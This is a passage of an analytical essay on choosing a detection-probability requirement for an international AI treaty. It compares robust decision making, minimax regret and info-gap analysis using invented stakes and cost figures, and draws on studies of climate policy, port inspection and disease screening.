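Given the failure regions, the negotiators need to settle whether the stakes could exceed roughly 100. In the three illustrative takeoff states, this depends on whether a project with a small fraction of the leading developers' chips could pull ahead of lawful projects. Whether the stakes are 2 or 50 makes little difference to the case for 95%, so unless monitoring is expensive, the negotiators can postpone the dispute between people who expect slow growth and people who expect compute to limit progress.

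Measuring how much research slows when a team has few chips would be more useful here than forecasting when superintelligence would arrive in an open race. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold cut in chips slows research sixfold, but the range around that estimate is wide. Laboratories could test this by giving the same automated researchers a thirtieth of their usual computing power and comparing what they find with what they find at the usual level.

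The stakes also depend on how likely a government is to cheat. With the earlier invented figures of $20 trillion in harm and $10 billion a unit, stakes of 115 correspond to a 5.75% chance of an attempt. So a government that thought attempts were rare enough could support a 95% detection requirement even if it accepted that a missed project would be disastrous. Two delegations with the same view of takeoff might still disagree about 95% because they disagree about each other's honesty.

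Better cost estimates matter less for this choice. Quadrupling the cost from half a unit to two raises the upper failure point by only about two-thirds, while the stakes differ a hundredfold between takeoff states. Cost matters more at the bottom of the range, where doubling it creates the second failure region.

### Revising the options

A 95% requirement fails mainly at high stakes, which suggests raising it. A 98% requirement fails in only four of the 300 futures, all with double cost and stakes of 8 or less. No fixed requirement passes in all 300, because when monitoring costs two units, the requirement must be at most 91% to pass at stakes of 2 and at least 96.2% to pass at stakes of 200.

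An adaptive requirement, one that changes when specified evidence arrives, can pass where no fixed requirement does. In the double-cost case, a 90% requirement passes at stakes from 2 to about 77, and a 97% requirement passes from about 6 to beyond 200. The treaty could begin at 90% and move to 97% once the evidence suggested that stakes had risen. The evidence could be imprecise, because the parties could switch at any stakes between about 6 and 77 and keep their regret below 3.

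The last step is to compare the options side by side. In the adaptive row, the parties set the detection requirement at 98% if monitoring costs one unit or less. If it costs two units, they start at 90% and switch to 97% when stakes pass 20.

| Requirement | Futures (of 300) with regret above 3 | Largest regret | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 211 | 17.7 | Stakes above about 46 to 77, depending on cost |
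| 95% | 122 | 8.0 | High stakes, and the very lowest at double cost |
| 98% | 4 | 5.9 | Stakes of 8 or less at double cost |
| 99.5% | 18 | 8.6 | Stakes of 34 or less at double cost, and of 2 at one unit |
| Adaptive | 0 | 2.8 | Nowhere, if the parties learn the cost and the stakes in time |

The condition in the last cell is hard to meet. The top of Kokotajlo's range for building monitored sites is 18 months. If the parties took that long to tighten their monitoring, a covert project that started when the evidence appeared would be halfway to its goal in the software-feedback state. Companies and government laboratories would also hold much of the evidence about a software feedback loop, and their owners would have reasons to hide it. The parties could reduce the delay by installing the equipment for the 97% requirement at the start and using less of it, but they would then pay much of the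 cost that the lower requirement was supposed to save.

Negotiators can use probabilities again at this stage, when they need them only to choose between a few options. In the two-state model with a cost of one unit, 98% has a smaller average loss than 95% if the probability of high stakes is above 14%. The negotiators then need to agree only on whether the probability is above 14%. Even that may be difficult, since the METR survey's median forecasts of 8% and 20% fall on either side of 14% if they are again treated as probabilities of high stakes.

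### What analysts have done with the method

The test closest to the AI problem is Lempert and Collins (2007), *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, which simulates people who gain from polluting a lake but may push it past a threshold where it becomes eutrophic (algae take over and use up the oxygen), perhaps irreversibly. Nobody knows where the threshold is or how the lake would respond. Takeoff is similar because a software feedback loop might become self-sustaining at a level that nobody can identify beforehand.

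Lempert and Collins compared five ways of choosing how much to pollute. One maximised expected value and another followed the precautionary principle, the idea that one should avoid a possible catastrophe even without proof that it will happen. The other three were versions of robustness:

- giving up some of the best possible performance in return for less sensitivity to the assumptions;
- doing well enough over a wide range of futures;
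- keeping options open.

Similar strategies were the most robust under all three versions of robustness. Lempert and Collins concluded that these approaches keep the spirit of the precautionary principle and address some of its shortcomings. They also found that a robust strategy may be preferable to the expected-value strategy when uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough.

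The second condition applies to treaty talks too. If the only drafts under discussion were 95% and 99.5%, neither would keep regret below 3 over stakes from 2 to 200, even at a cost of one unit. Someone would have to propose a number in between, or an adaptive clause, before negotiators could use the method to find a robust option. The lake study is a simple simulation, though, and it shows how the rules perform when the modellers know the true structure of the problem, which negotiators of an AI treaty would not.

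An earlier RAND study used the procedure at a larger scale. As Mogensen and Thorstad recount it, Robalino and Lempert asked in 2000 when governments should add subsidies for new energy technology to a carbon tax. Their model simulated many separate decision-makers choosing how to use energy. There were too many combinations of the uncertain values to run them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five uncertainties that mattered most and calculated the regret of the tax alone, the subsidy alone, and both together.

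They found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if people differed in their preferences and either the new technologies became cheaper or better as more people used them, or people learned about the technologies by adopting them. They also mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy with these features. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or large, so anyone arguing against the subsidy knew which facts to dispute.

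Defence planners have also used the method. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the mix of munitions a military should buy, testing strategies against a wide range of plausible futures and finding one that was robust over many of them. This is a closer parallel to treaty monitoring in one respect, since munitions buyers and the designers of monitoring both have to commit money before they know what an adversary will do.

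Researchers have studied how people use and perceive the tools of robust decision making, but nobody yet knows whether the resulting policies turned out better. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is fairly new and that analysts recommend it for decisions whose effects appear over decades.

### Proposals for AI governance

Mengesha proposes RDM as an alternative framework for frontier AI policy. The argument starts from the published safety policies in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise extra safeguards when their models reach certain levels of capability. Mengesha thinks these policies work reasonably well for controlling one company's releases but barely address how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

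To fill that gap, Mengesha suggests a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be compared to find gaps and conflicts. Organisations with better plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that did not act when their own triggers occurred could forfeit a bond.

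Parties to an AI treaty could use a similar arrangement to agree on adaptive requirements. Each government would say in advance what evidence of faster takeoff would lead it to accept tighter monitoring, and the others could check whether the triggers were compatible. Mengesha cites experiments that make this seem worthwhile. In games where a group must invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe, cooperation collapses when the players don't know where the danger threshold lies, even though they all want the cooperative outcome. Because they are unsure what the others will do, they become less confident that joint action will happen.

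The registry is based on the idea of testing plans against many futures, but a panel would choose the scenarios and organisations would write the plans. It does not include the computer model that a full RDM analysis needs. Advocates on internet forums have proposed open-source models that would generate tens of thousands of AI futures for think tanks to test their strategies on. No one seems to have published a full RDM analysis for AI policy. The 300 futures above illustrate the method, but they come from a two-variable formula with invented numbers.

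### Who chooses the futures and the tolerance

Under RDM, the parties do not have to agree on probabilities, but they still have to agree on which futures to include. At a cost of one unit, a tolerance of 3 can cover stakes that vary by a factor of about 308. If the lowest stakes are 2, a delegation could raise the highest to about 616 before every requirement failed. If it insisted on stakes of 2,000, the parties would have to raise their tolerance to almost 4 to find any acceptable requirement. The band of acceptable requirements is less fragile than the single minimax regret answer, but the highest and lowest stakes still determine its edges.

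The tolerance for regret has no scientific basis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in this literature on how small the regret must be. They presume that decision-makers choose the level. Governments that want light monitoring and governments that want very strict monitoring would both try to set the tolerance high, because a higher tolerance admits both laxer and stricter requirements.

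Analysts sometimes measure regret as a proportion of the best achievable result instead of as an absolute amount. In the detection model, this lowers the best requirement from 97.7% to 95.6%, where the loss is at most 1.9 times the smallest possible loss. The proportional measure favours laxer monitoring because, when stakes are low, the smallest possible loss is small and overspending is large relative to it.

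A less visible problem arises when no option passes in every future and analysts instead count the futures in which each option passes. The 300 futures had evenly spaced stakes, so there were ten times as many between 20 and 200 as between 2 and 20. If the analysts had spaced the stakes by equal ratios, each of those ranges would have had the same number of futures, and the results would have been different even though nothing about the world had changed.

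| Requirement | Share of futures that fail, stakes evenly spaced | Share that fail, stakes spaced by equal ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 41% | 16% |
| 98% | 1% | 11% |
| 99.5% | 6% | 25% |

With even spacing, 99.5% looks much more robust than 95%, but with equal ratios the order reverses. Counting futures treats them as equally probable, so the choice of spacing is in effect a forecast, and nobody has defended it. A careful analyst would try several spacings and report only conclusions that hold under all of them. Here, the conclusion that 98% fails least often holds under both spacings.

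The problem doesn't arise for a requirement that passes in every future, because there is no need to count futures. Negotiators therefore have good reason to look for such a requirement, even an adaptive one, before they accept one that passes "in most futures".

### The philosophical case for "good enough"

RDM analysts often say the method only organises a problem and leaves the choice to the decision-maker, but some of its developers recommend a rule for choosing, which philosophers call robust satisficing. Satisficing means accepting something good enough instead of searching for the best. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes the rule as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

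Mogensen and Thorstad treat this rule as a serious standard for decisions and test it against two worries, one of which is that "the widest set" implicitly relies on probabilities, as the spacing example suggests. Their defence of robustness begins with the point that the expected-value rule may favour a policy that is best under one's best-guess probabilities but disastrous under others that the evidence does not exclude.

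One response is to evaluate each option across all the probabilities the evidence allows. But saying that an option does well on "more" of them requires a way to measure how many there are. Savage had objected long before that a set of weighted probabilities reduces to a single one. For example, if a government treats every probability of high stakes from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, their average is 50%, which is the precise forecast the government had said it could not make. The expected-value rule then gives 99.0%.

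Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to Savage's objection, which assumes that exactly one of the probabilities is correct and that we don't know which. Some philosophers reject this assumption because they think that when evidence is poor, the right attitude is itself imprecise. The probabilities in the set are then parts of one vague opinion rather than rival candidates for the truth, and a measure over them would show how much of that opinion favours an option, without being a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this will seem, partly because RDM analysts often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists.

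They consider the worry harder to answer when analysts count futures instead of assigning them probabilities, as is usual. Exactly one future will happen, so equal weights on futures closely resemble equal probabilities. The spacing problem is therefore a serious objection to any claim that a detection requirement is robust because it passes in, say, 90% of simulated futures.

The other worry is that robust satisficing settles for an acceptable option when one could choose the option that is best under the largest range of probabilities. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed this alternative rule in the 1960s, and Lempert has cited it as an inspiration for RDM. Mogensen and Thorstad respond by treating each probability distribution as a voter. Each votes only for its favourite option under Starr's rule, whereas under robust satisficing it approves every option it finds acceptable,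 as in approval voting.

Starr's rule chooses the option that is best over the largest share of possible probabilities, so similar options can lose by splitting that share. Suppose negotiators in the two-state model have drafts requiring 95%, 99% and 99.5%. The 99% draft has the smallest average loss over 50% of the possible probabilities of high stakes, against 31% for the 99.5% draft and 19% for the 95% draft, so the rule chooses it. If negotiators add a draft requiring 98.5%, the 99% draft's share falls to 29% and the rule chooses the 99.5% draft, which still has 31%, so adding a laxer option makes the treaty stricter.

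Approval voting avoids this by scoring each draft by the share of probabilities at which its average loss is at most 5.5 units. The 99% draft scores 44%, the 95% draft 24% and the 99.5% draft 19%. The new 98.5% draft scores 43%, but adding it doesn't change the other scores, so the 99% draft still wins. This is a considerable advantage for a treaty, because delegations can always write another draft.

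It depends on using a fixed standard, but RDM analysts normally judge options by regret. An option's regret depends on which other options are available, so the effect Chernoff objected to returns. The invented proposal to close all large data centres would add 4.3 units to the regret of every detection requirement at high stakes. The whole band from 97.1% to 99.1% would disappear, although the requirements themselves had not changed.

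Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret standard and prefer a fixed threshold, such as a maximum loss. They give a further reason that applies to global catastrophes, including risks from artificial intelligence. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if we found out that nobody could have prevented it, but an unavoidable disaster adds nothing to regret. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had defended regret on the ground that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that irrelevant options do not affect the choice.

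Suppose instead that a requirement in the detection model is acceptable if its loss is at most 10 units at all stakes from 2 to 200. Requirements from 96.7% to 99.995% pass. The upper end is very strict because a fixed limit does little to prevent waste when stakes are low, as loss is always largest at high stakes. At 99.995%, a government facing low stakes would spend almost 10 units when it could have kept its total loss to 1.69, which the regret standard does not allow.

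Mogensen and Thorstad allow for this kind of problem by treating "robustly good enough" as a condition an option must meet, after which other considerations can decide. A government could then choose the cheapest requirement that passes, which here is 96.7%. This combination seems sensible for a treaty, because the fixed limit protects against disaster and can't be manipulated by adding drafts, while choosing the cheapest option restrains the monitoring. But the chosen requirement would depend almost entirely on the limit, and a limit below 6.30 would rule out every requirement.

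They acknowledge that their case for satisficing is limited. Approval voting beats voting for one favourite, but a voting system that needs no threshold might be better still. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule. Info-gap analysis also starts from a fixed minimum, but it measures robustness by how wrong a best estimate can be before the minimum is missed, not by the number of futures in which the minimum is met. Hall, Lempert and colleagues have compared it with RDM on climate policy, according to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011).

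## Info-gap analysis

In an info-gap analysis, the decision-maker works out how wrong her best estimate could be before each option would miss a stated minimum, and prefers the option that tolerates the largest error. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method, which grew out of his theory of mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. For example, an engineer who has only a rough idea of the load on a beam can still calculate how much heavier than estimated the load could be before the beam broke. The "gap" is between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly, as Ben-Haim explained on the blog Integration and Implementation Insights (2019).

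### Estimate, error ranges and minimum

Besides a list of options and a formula for their results, the method needs three things:

- a best estimate of whatever is uncertain;
- a family of error ranges around the estimate, which grow steadily wider;
- a minimum acceptable result.

*Risk and Uncertainty in Bio-surveillance having Imperfect Detection Rates*, by Fox and Thompson, sets out two conditions that the ranges must meet. A range that allows no error contains only the estimate, and every wider range contains all the narrower ones. The method doesn't require probabilities for the values inside a range or a figure for how wide the true range is. An option's robustness is the size of the widest range in which it meets the minimum at every value.

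In the detection model, the uncertain quantity is the stakes, *A*. Suppose the negotiators' best estimate is 20, which is ten times the low stakes of 2 and a tenth of the high stakes of 200. If that estimate is off by up to 50%, the true stakes lie between 10 and 30. Suppose also that the largest loss they can tolerate is 5 units, or $50 billion at the invented price of $10 billion a unit. The estimate of 20 and the limit of 5 units are also invented.

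Loss rises with the stakes, so a requirement meets the limit throughout a range if it meets it at the top. For an error of *h*, the top of the range is 20 × (1 + *h*). The loss there is −ln(*m*) + 20 × (1 + *h*) × *m*, where *m* is the miss probability. Setting this equal to 5 and solving for *h* gives

robustness = (5 + ln(*m*)) / (20 × *m*) − 1

| Detection probability | Cost of monitoring | Highest stakes at which the loss is at most 5 | Robustness |
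|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 27.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 3.00 | 40.1 | 100% |
| 98.2% | 4.00 | 54.6 | 173% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 39.5 | 97% |
| 99.5% | 5.30 | None | None |

A 95% requirement has the smallest loss if the estimate is right, and it stays within the limit until the stakes are about double the estimate. A 98.2% requirement has a loss one unit higher but stays within the limit until the stakes reach almost 55, which makes it the most robust. A 99.5% requirement exceeds the limit even if the estimate is right, because monitoring alone costs more than 5 units.

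Robustness is highest when the negotiators spend all but one unit of the tolerable loss on monitoring. Beyond that point, robustness falls because further spending reduces the remaining allowance by a larger proportion than it reduces the miss probability. The same rule gives the most robust requirement for any other limit on tolerable loss.

| Largest tolerable loss | Most robust requirement | Highest stakes it tolerates | Robustness |
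|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.0% | 20.1 | 0.4% |
| 4.5 | 97.0% | 33.1 | 66% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 54.6 | 173% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 148 | 642% |
| 7 | 99.75% | 403 | 1,917% |

The first row illustrates a point from the abstract of a 2019 chapter by Ben-Haim, which Sniedovich (2022) reproduces in a review. People who demand the result that their best knowledge predicts leave no room for that knowledge to be wrong. A government that insists on a loss of 4 can have it only if the stakes are almost exactly 20 or lower. To get any protection against error, it has to accept a higher loss than its estimate predicts.

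A government that tolerates a larger loss gets a stricter detection requirement, because the method uses the extra allowance to guard against higher stakes. A government that wanted lighter monitoring could therefore argue in negotiations for a lower limit on losses. This would look more cautious, but lowering the limit from 5 to 4.5 would allow about 65% more misses.

Ben-Haim adds a second measure, opportuneness, which is the smallest error in the estimate that would make a better-than-expected result possible. A lower value is better. Suppose a government would count a loss of 3.5 units as a windfall. With a 95% requirement, it gets one if the stakes are about 10, half the estimate. With a 98.2% requirement, it can never get one, because monitoring alone costs 4 units. The two measures favor different requirements here, and the method doesn't specify how to weigh them.

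Changing the estimate of 20 rescales every robustness figure but doesn't change which requirement is the most robust, so a government that expects stakes of 5 and one that expects 40 would both choose 98.2% if they accepted the same limit of 5. This is attractive for rivals who can't agree on a forecast. However, the result holds only if nothing besides the stakes is uncertain, and each government would still have its own view of the loss it could bear.

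### Studies of inspection

Researchers have applied the method to problems much like treaty monitoring, in which an inspector cannot check everything and doesn't know how likely a violation is. Moffitt, Stranlund and Field (2005), in *Inspections to Avert Terrorism*, studied how many incoming shipping containers to search for a terrorist weapon when the probability of an attack is unknown. Searching more always reduces the risk of a successful attack. But once they counted the cost of searching, more inspection did not always increase robustness, the assurance of a minimum level of expected utility. The rise and fall between 90% and 99.5% in the detection model has the same cause.

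A companion study, *Robust Inspection for Invasive Species with a Limited Budget* (Moffitt, Stranlund and colleagues, 2006), considers a hypothetical port that receives 1,000 vessels a year. With some unknown probability, one of them carries a harmful species whose arrival would cost $100 million. The port can spend $5 million on inspections, which pays for at most 224 vessels because the cost rises roughly with the square of the number inspected.

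Their minimum acceptable result was that of inspecting 950 vessels, which would cost about $90 million, more than the port could afford. That plan would leave a 5% chance of missing the species even if it was certainly on board. For each smaller number of inspections, they calculated the highest probability of an infested vessel at which every risk-averse person would still prefer the smaller plan. This was 52.1% for 68 inspections. Their formula gives 43.4% for 224 inspections, which would use the whole budget, so spending all of it was less robust than spending a fraction.

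The result is fragile. The 950-vessel plan costs nearly as much as the disaster it is meant to prevent, which makes it easy to outperform. By the same formula, inspecting no vessels gives 50.8%, almost as good as the best affordable plan. If the loss were $120 million instead of $100 million, the most robust affordable choice would be to spend the entire budget. The study also lists the cost of 68 inspections as about $5 million, but its own formula gives less than half a million.

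Moffitt and colleagues showed that their approach offers no advantage when the possible loss is far greater than the cost of near-complete inspection, because it then amounts to spending the budget. An AI treaty would probably be such a case if a covert project could bring a decisive advantage. The study is therefore weak support for light monitoring of AI, although it does show that the definition of robustness should include the cost of inspection.

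Fox and Thompson's example leaves out cost, and more screening always helps, so a planner who follows it will always want more. Airport staff are looking for a previously unknown chemical woven into a passenger's clothes. They have no test for it and only a guessed 5% chance of noticing it. They must achieve at least 75% of the performance they would get by screening everyone. Screening half the passengers barely meets this requirement if the guesses are right, so its robustness is about zero. Screening 60% meets it even if the guesses are wrong by 20%, and screening 70% meets it even if they are wrong by half.

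In the most careful of these studies, *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) considered how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. They adapted the earlier model of Moffitt's group to allow for testing errors. Their test catches 99.99% of diseased animals and clears 99.9% of healthy ones, but a healthy herd would still have only a 78% chance of passing if inspectors tested every animal. A positive result means slaughtering the herd, at a cost of 100,000 units, while a missed infection costs 10 million.

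The uncertain quantity was the probability that any one animal carries the disease, and the ranges ran from zero upwards.

| Largest tolerable expected loss (millions) | Most robust number of animals to test | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.066% |
| 2.5 | 8 | 0.118% |
| 3.5 | 11 | 0.180% |

Here too, a higher tolerable loss leads to more testing. But the most robust sample size can be only slightly better than the alternatives. If the tolerable loss is 2.5 million, testing eight animals keeps losses within that limit up to an infection probability of 0.118%, compared with 0.116% for testing one. Anyone using the method to set a treaty requirement should therefore consider the size of the differences as well as the ranking.

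Troffaes and Gosling then solved the same problem by another method. They considered every probability distribution over infection rates up to some limit, and rejected a given number of tests only if another number did better on average under all of the distributions. With the limit at 0.118%, this left any number from one to eight. The info-gap answer, eight, was the strictest of these. Analysts could look for a similar range in a treaty negotiation, where the delegations might want room to bargain.

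### The worst-case rule under another name

Troffaes and Gosling also proved more generally that if the worst expected loss of every option rises as the error range widens, the info-gap choice is the same as the option with the smallest worst loss over an error range of matching size. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich had already made this criticism more strongly. In 2006 he began a campaign against the spread of info-gap theory in Australia, and he calls the theory a "voodoo decision theory".

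Sniedovich (2007) gives his full argument in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*. He recasts info-gap analysis as a game against an imaginary opponent. The decision-maker names an option and a range, and the opponent picks the worst value in that range. The decision-maker scores the width of the range if the result still meets the minimum, and zero otherwise. Under the worst-case rule, she chooses the option and range with the highest guaranteed score, which gives the same option as info-gap analysis.

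In the detection model, suppose a negotiator will tolerate a loss of up to 5 units. A 95% detection requirement keeps the loss just under 5 for stakes up to 40, which allows for a 100% error in her estimate of the stakes. At stakes of 50, the loss rises to 5.50 and exceeds her limit. The most robust requirement is 98.2%, which keeps the loss within the limit for stakes up to 54.6. The ordinary worst-case rule gives the same requirement if 54.6 is the highest possible stake. Raising the tolerable loss to 6.30 raises the most robust requirement to 99.5%, which is also the worst-case answer for stakes up to 200.

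According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim replies that info-gap analysis can't be the worst-case rule because an info-gap model of uncertainty has no worst case. The ranges can grow without limit, and no value is the worst of all. Sniedovich's web page *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* quotes Ben-Haim's claim that his theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty".

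Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, because each range contains a worst value even when there is none overall. Ben-Haim may be close to accepting a version of this, since a 2009 paper he co-wrote on managing cholesterol informally discusses a very similar equivalence, according to Troffaes and Gosling.

In practice, the two methods still differ in what the parties must agree on. Under the worst-case rule, they agree on the highest stakes and calculate the loss they must be prepared to bear, whereas in an info-gap analysis they agree on the loss and calculate the highest stakes their requirement covers. Governments have some experience of deciding how much loss to accept, but none of estimating the largest gain from a covert AI project. The info-gap question is therefore probably easier for them to answer, even though both methods lead to the same set of possible requirements.

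### Searching only near the estimate

Sniedovich's more serious criticism is that the method tests options only near an estimate. Under severe uncertainty that estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so the tests give little reason to call the options robust. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* compares this to feeding a rumour into a model and expecting a reliable decision to come out. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012), published in a risk-analysis journal, repeats the criticism and describes the method's robustness measure as an existing concept called the radius of stability.

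Sniedovich's own example is an investor who divides her money between two securities. She estimates their future values at 16 and 14 and wants an average of at least 10. The most robust choice is to put 60% of her money in the first security. That share rises to 100% as her estimates move to 20 and 10, and falls to zero as they move to 10 and 20. Sniedovich sees no reason to prefer one of these answers to another when the investor has little idea which estimate is right.

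He also proved that the answer doesn't depend on the width of the full range of possibilities, as long as that range extends a little beyond what the chosen option tolerates. The most robust detection requirement is 98.2% whether the highest conceivable stakes are 60, 200 or 2,000. The table gives the losses outside the range the method covered.

| Detection probability | Loss at stakes of 20 | Loss at 50 | Loss at 200 | Loss at 2,000 |
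|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.00 | 5.50 | 13.00 | 103.00 |
| 98.2% | 4.37 | 4.92 | 7.66 | 40.63 |
| 99.5% | 5.40 | 5.55 | 6.30 | 15.30 |

The method rejects 99.5% because its loss is always slightly over the limit. At stakes of 200 or more, though, 99.5% is much better than the other two requirements. A government that could not survive a loss above 5 units would be right to ignore this advantage, since all three requirements would ruin it at those stakes. For most governments, a loss of 5.4 units is only slightly worse than one of 5, while a loss of 40 is much worse.

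Ignoring the full range can also make the requirement too strict. If the negotiators raise the tolerable loss to 10 units, the most robust requirement is 99.988%, which tolerates stakes of about 8,100. They would spend 9 units on monitoring to guard against stakes that may be far beyond anything they believe possible. If they accepted that stakes cannot exceed 200, a requirement of 96.7% would keep the loss within 10 units, with 3.4 units spent on monitoring.

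The same insensitivity is an advantage in treaty negotiations. Under both the worst-case rule and minimax regret, a delegation can tighten the requirement by adding a far-fetched takeoff state. Adding one doesn't change an info-gap requirement if the limit on losses stays fixed, so delegations would have to argue about the limit instead.

### When the cost is uncertain too

When only the stakes are uncertain, the estimate doesn't affect the ranking. But Sniedovich's investor faces two uncertain quantities, and so would real negotiators, who know the cost of monitoring about as poorly as they know the stakes.

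Suppose that both the cost and the stakes could exceed their estimates by the same percentage. An error of *h* then multiplies the whole loss by 1 + *h*, so the most robust requirement is the one with the smallest estimated loss. In the table, the estimated cost is still one unit for each 2.7-fold cut in the miss probability, and the tolerable loss is still 5.

| Estimated stakes | Most robust requirement | Robustness |
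|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 51% |
| 20 | 95% | 25% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 7% |

The estimate now determines the detection requirement, so two governments that disagree about takeoff will disagree about it too. The method also protects them no better against higher stakes than treating the estimate as certain would.

The result also depends on the shape of the error ranges. If the percentage error in the cost can be only a tenth as large as the error in the stakes, an estimate of 20 gives 97.2% instead of 95%, with a robustness of 94%. That ratio might be reasonable, because estimates of the stakes from takeoff models differ by far larger factors than engineers' estimates of equipment costs. But to choose it, the negotiators have to judge how well they know one quantity compared with the other, which is close to a judgment about probabilities, even if they never write one down.

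Ben-Haim responds to the worry about poor estimates by arguing that they are the reason to use info-gap theory. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* quotes him as writing in 2007 that probability theory is enough for people who understand a system well. He argues that info-gap theory is for people whose data and models may be far wrong, particularly when they can't tell how far. In a 2010 paper, he and Davidovitch added that robustness can be calculated without a known worst case.

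That is a fair defence against the demand that analysts first set bounds on what is possible, since nobody can confidently state the highest conceivable stakes of a covert AI project. But it does not explain why tolerating errors near the estimate should matter if the truth is no more likely to be there than anywhere else.

Some users of info-gap analysis have tried to justify it by adding an assumption about likelihood. The engineer Jim Hall and his co-author Harvey assumed in 2009 that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. In 2010, Hine and Hall assumed that the true value would be clustered to some extent around the estimate, in a cluster of unknown size. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* objects that Ben-Haim's theory contains no such assumption and that he claims it needs none. The assumption makes the method more sensible, but it brings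 back some of the agreement about likelihood that the method was supposed to avoid.

It also fits AI takeoff badly. The estimate of 20 lies between a cluster of mild states and a software-feedback state with stakes of 200, and it may not match any model that a forecaster believes. If a small project either can or cannot achieve a feedback loop, middling stakes might be the least likely. Negotiators could repeat the analysis around each of the main takeoff models, as Sniedovich recommends in general, but they would then need another rule for choosing between the answers.

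### The comparison with robust decision making

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compares info-gap analysis with RDM by using each to evaluate paths for greenhouse gas emissions. It assumes that the climate might respond abruptly beyond some unknown threshold, and that governments could learn about the threshold over time. Each method had an experienced advocate on the team, since Lempert helped to create RDM and Hall had published several info-gap studies.

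The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that both represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and look for strategies that are insensitive to that uncertainty. The methods differ in the order of the analysis, in how they treat losses and gains, and in how they handle imprecise probabilities.

The detection model illustrates how much such differences can matter. With a fixed limit of 10 units and stakes from 2 to 200, an RDM analyst can recommend 96.7%, the lowest requirement that passes, while an info-gap analyst recommends 99.988%. With a limit of 5, the RDM analyst finds that no requirement passes at every stake up to 200 and looks for better options, perhaps an adaptive one. The info-gap analyst recommends 98.2% and reports that it is safe up to stakes of 55. Both results would be useful to negotiators.

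A draft of the climate study said that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarise trade-offs to inform the decision-maker's judgment. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* points out that this contradicts Ben-Haim's books, in which greater robustness means a better option for any given minimum. The draft's modest view seems more useful, because the ranking depends on a minimum that somebody has to choose, and a table of requirements under several minimums gives a minister more information than a single winner would.

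In the same review, Sniedovich notes that the draft compared four strategies over only 2,662 futures, using a modified version of the DICE climate model. He argues that with so few futures, the researchers could easily have checked every strategy in every one instead of working outwards from an estimate. He also complains that they did not publish the function that converts each future into a result, so he could not check their findings. His point about checking every future also applies to small treaty models. When a computer can quickly test every listed combination of stakes and cost, negotiators have little reason to examine only those nearest an estimate.

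## How the requirement affects cheating and the chance of a treaty

Minimax regret, robust decision making and info-gap analysis treat the unknown facts as fixed. That is reasonable for takeoff, since whether a software feedback loop is possible doesn't depend on a treaty's inspection rules. But governments react to the detection requirement when they decide whether to sign and whether to cheat. Negotiators can still use the three methods if they include these reactions in the loss formula, but they then have to estimate how governments will behave as well as how AI will behave.

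### Deterrence

The original formula, −ln(*m*) + *A* × *m*, assumes a fixed chance that a rival attempts a covert project. Suppose instead that attempts fall in proportion to the miss probability, so that a rival with a 10% chance of escaping detection is a tenth as likely to try as one that nobody is watching. Better monitoring then reduces the harm twice, and the loss becomes

−ln(*m*) + *A* × *m*²

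The best miss probability is now 1/√(2*A*) instead of 1/*A*. The stakes in the table are still the invented values of 2 and 200.

| | Attempts don't respond | Attempts fall in proportion to *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Best detection, low stakes | 50% | 50% |
| Best detection, high stakes | 99.5% | 95% |
| Minimax regret | 97.7% | 89.2% |
| Largest regret at that requirement | 2.11 | 1.06 |

A cheater would escape detection ten times as often under a 95% requirement as under a 99.5% requirement, but far fewer governments would try to cheat if deterrence worked. If a rival would attempt a project 10% of the time without monitoring, the chance of an attempt that succeeds undetected is 0.025% under a 95% requirement with working deterrence, and 0.05% under a 99.5% requirement with no deterrence.

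The relevant *m* is the one on the cheater's best route. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator chooses the route where monitors are least likely to catch it, so a system detects violations about as well as its weakest part. Raising the detection rate at declared data centres from 95% to 99% would not deter a violator that could use a hidden site with a 50% chance of escaping detection. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards*, a conference paper on nuclear inspections, analyses the allocation of inspectors as a contest between an inspectorate and a cheater. It argues against setting the same minimum detection probability for every state regardless of its nuclear facilities.

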